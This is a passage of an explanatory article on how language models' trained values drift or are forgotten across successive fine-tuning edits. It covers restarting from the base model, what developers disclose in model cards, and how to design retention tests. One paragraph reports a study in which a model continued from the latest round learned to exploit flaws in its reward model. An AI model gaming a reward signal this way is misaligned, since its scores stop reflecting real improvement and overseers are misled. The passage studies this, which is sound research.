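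Another option, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to those weights most heavily. In Li and colleagues' six-task sequence, EWC had the highest final harmlessness score of any method, 61.8, but its average across all the tasks was only 46.2.

### Starting again from the base

Retraining from an early model avoids carrying damage from one edit to the next. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared this approach with continuing from the latest model over four rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest model's answers, trained a reward model to predict those preferences, and trained the language model to score well on it. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could check whether the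 answers were really improving.

Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model, with the preferences from every round pooled, gave the most reliable results. Continuing from the latest model did much worse. In the second round, the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, and it did not recover in the third or fourth round, when its average true score stayed at or below zero. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting model and its final model led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

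Most configurations used eight random seeds, so this is stronger evidence than most studies of value training provide. But the language model had only 410 million weights. All four rounds also taught the same preferences, so the experiment did not test whether restarting preserves several different values. Results on Qiu and colleagues' historical sequence were less clear, because with DPO, continuing from the latest model worked about as well as restarting.

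Retraining takes more compute as the number of edits grows. If every round adds one batch of data and trains on all the batches so far, 20 rounds require 210 batches of training instead of 20. Wolf and colleagues note that repeated restarts limit how far the model can improve. Restarting also leaves some path dependence if each new batch compares answers that an earlier model wrote, as in their experiment.

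### What developers have published

Developers disclose little about whether a new model's values come from fresh training or from the previous model. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model in every round of its 2022 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes pre-training on general data, then post-training that included demonstrations of correct refusals. This suggests that xAI taught refusals anew for that model, though it doesn't rule out reuse of earlier work.

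Google gives more information about which models derive from which. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states the same about Gemma 4, an open model. Other models do build on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes that model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash as the model's base. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for robots, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the documented chain from Gemini 3 Flash includes at least three models.

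However, "based on" could mean that Google continued training the finished model, which had already been through value training, or that it returned to the same pre-trained weights and repeated the value training. The cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash do not specify which. The difference matters more as releases become more frequent, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026.

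The baseline for the published safety scores also changes between releases. Google compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash. It reports only the changes in score, and warns that they are not directly comparable with results in earlier model cards because the tests have improved. Outsiders therefore can't add up the changes to estimate drift over several releases. Google does apply some fixed standards, including launch thresholds for child safety, and it may track long-term changes internally.

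### Scoring every value after every edit

A stability test should start with a retention table, with a row for each edit and a column for each value. Bhandari and colleagues' scores on HH-RLHF are a small example. Each cell gives the preference margin relative to the original model, followed by the accuracy.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| After helpfulness training | 0.731 (66.1%) | −0.362 (41.1%) |
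| After harmlessness training | 0.228 (55.4%) | 0.609 (59.7%) |

The drop from the top to the bottom of the first column shows how much helpfulness the model lost. The upper right cell shows that helpfulness training had already damaged harmlessness before harmlessness training began. The second stage therefore started from a lower harmlessness margin, and raised it by 0.971 to reach only 0.609. Harmlessness training raised the margin by 0.925 when it came first, so the earlier helpfulness edit did not make harmlessness harder to learn, although the final margin alone might suggest that it did.

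A full table would also have columns for values that no edit targeted, because value edits can change those too. Before each edit, developers should write down which values it is meant to change, so that they don't count a deliberate reversal as forgetting.

The margin should not be the only score, because it can rise even when the good answer becomes less likely. For example, it rises if training makes a good answer ten times less likely and a bad answer a thousand times less likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that the change in the correct answer's probability was a better guide to choosing a model than the margin or accuracy.

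### The rest of the test

The retention table is only one part of the test. Each of the other parts detects a problem that the rest can miss.

| Part of the test | What it detects | Why other parts can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Every value after every edit | Which edit caused a loss | Final scores combine the effects of all the edits |
| Several orders | Damage that occurs only in some orders | A single order may happen to be a safe one |
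| Several random seeds | Differences due to chance | A gap between two runs can look like an effect of order |
| Joint training | How much of a loss comes from the sequence | The edits may conflict even when made together |
| A fixed reference | Slow drift | Each model may differ little from the one before |
| Capability tests | Loss of reasoning or knowledge | Value scores can rise while abilities fall |
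| A common further edit | Hidden history | The models may match on every current score |

Existing studies include only some of these parts. Bhandari and colleagues used a fixed reference and both orders, but they used only one seed and did not include joint training. Li and colleagues included joint training and three orders, but no common further edit. Liu and colleagues used further edits, two additional seeds and eight capability tests, but their sequences had at most three stages.

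Three orders are too few to reliably find a rare failure. If one order in ten is harmful, three random orders have only a 27% chance of including a harmful one, and a developer would need 29 for a 95% chance. Choosing the orders systematically helps when fewer runs are possible. For example, six edits can be arranged in six orders so that each edit occupies every position once and directly follows every other edit once. With three seeds per order, this requires 108 training stages, plus joint training with each seed.

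Developers should compare sequential training with joint training separately for each value. In Li and colleagues' experiment, plain sequential training and joint training both scored 50.2 on HH-RLHF harmlessness, but on Safe-RLHF sequential training scored 43.1, 17 points below joint training's 60.1. A developer who had only the sequential scores could not tell that joint training would have done better on Safe-RLHF but not on HH-RLHF.

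A fixed reference matters because random variation can hide a steady decline. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If each edit lowers accuracy by half a point, comparing each model with the previous one will usually show no significant change. After 20 edits, accuracy has fallen by ten points, which a comparison with the original model would easily detect. If the test questions change, the developer must rerun the old models on the new questions.

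Capability tests should follow every edit for the same reason. Filtering the training data, as Kim and colleagues did, can reduce the loss of general ability, but they designed their filter for that purpose, not to protect earlier values.

To apply the common further edit, developers should train a copy of each final model on the same small dataset and compare how much the copies' values change. They should push all the copies in the same direction, which Liu and colleagues did not always do with their near-neutral models. Before this training, they should compare the models' confidence as well as their answers. It is best to include an unrelated edit too, since Lu and colleagues found that training on arithmetic could reveal differences in how well refusals last.

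Temporary changes to a model's internal states take less compute than further training, but they are a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues tried to reverse the lean of Llama models that had switched from Republican to Democratic over three stages. Adding a vector to the models' internal states flipped only 7% of answers, while fine-tuning flipped 83%.
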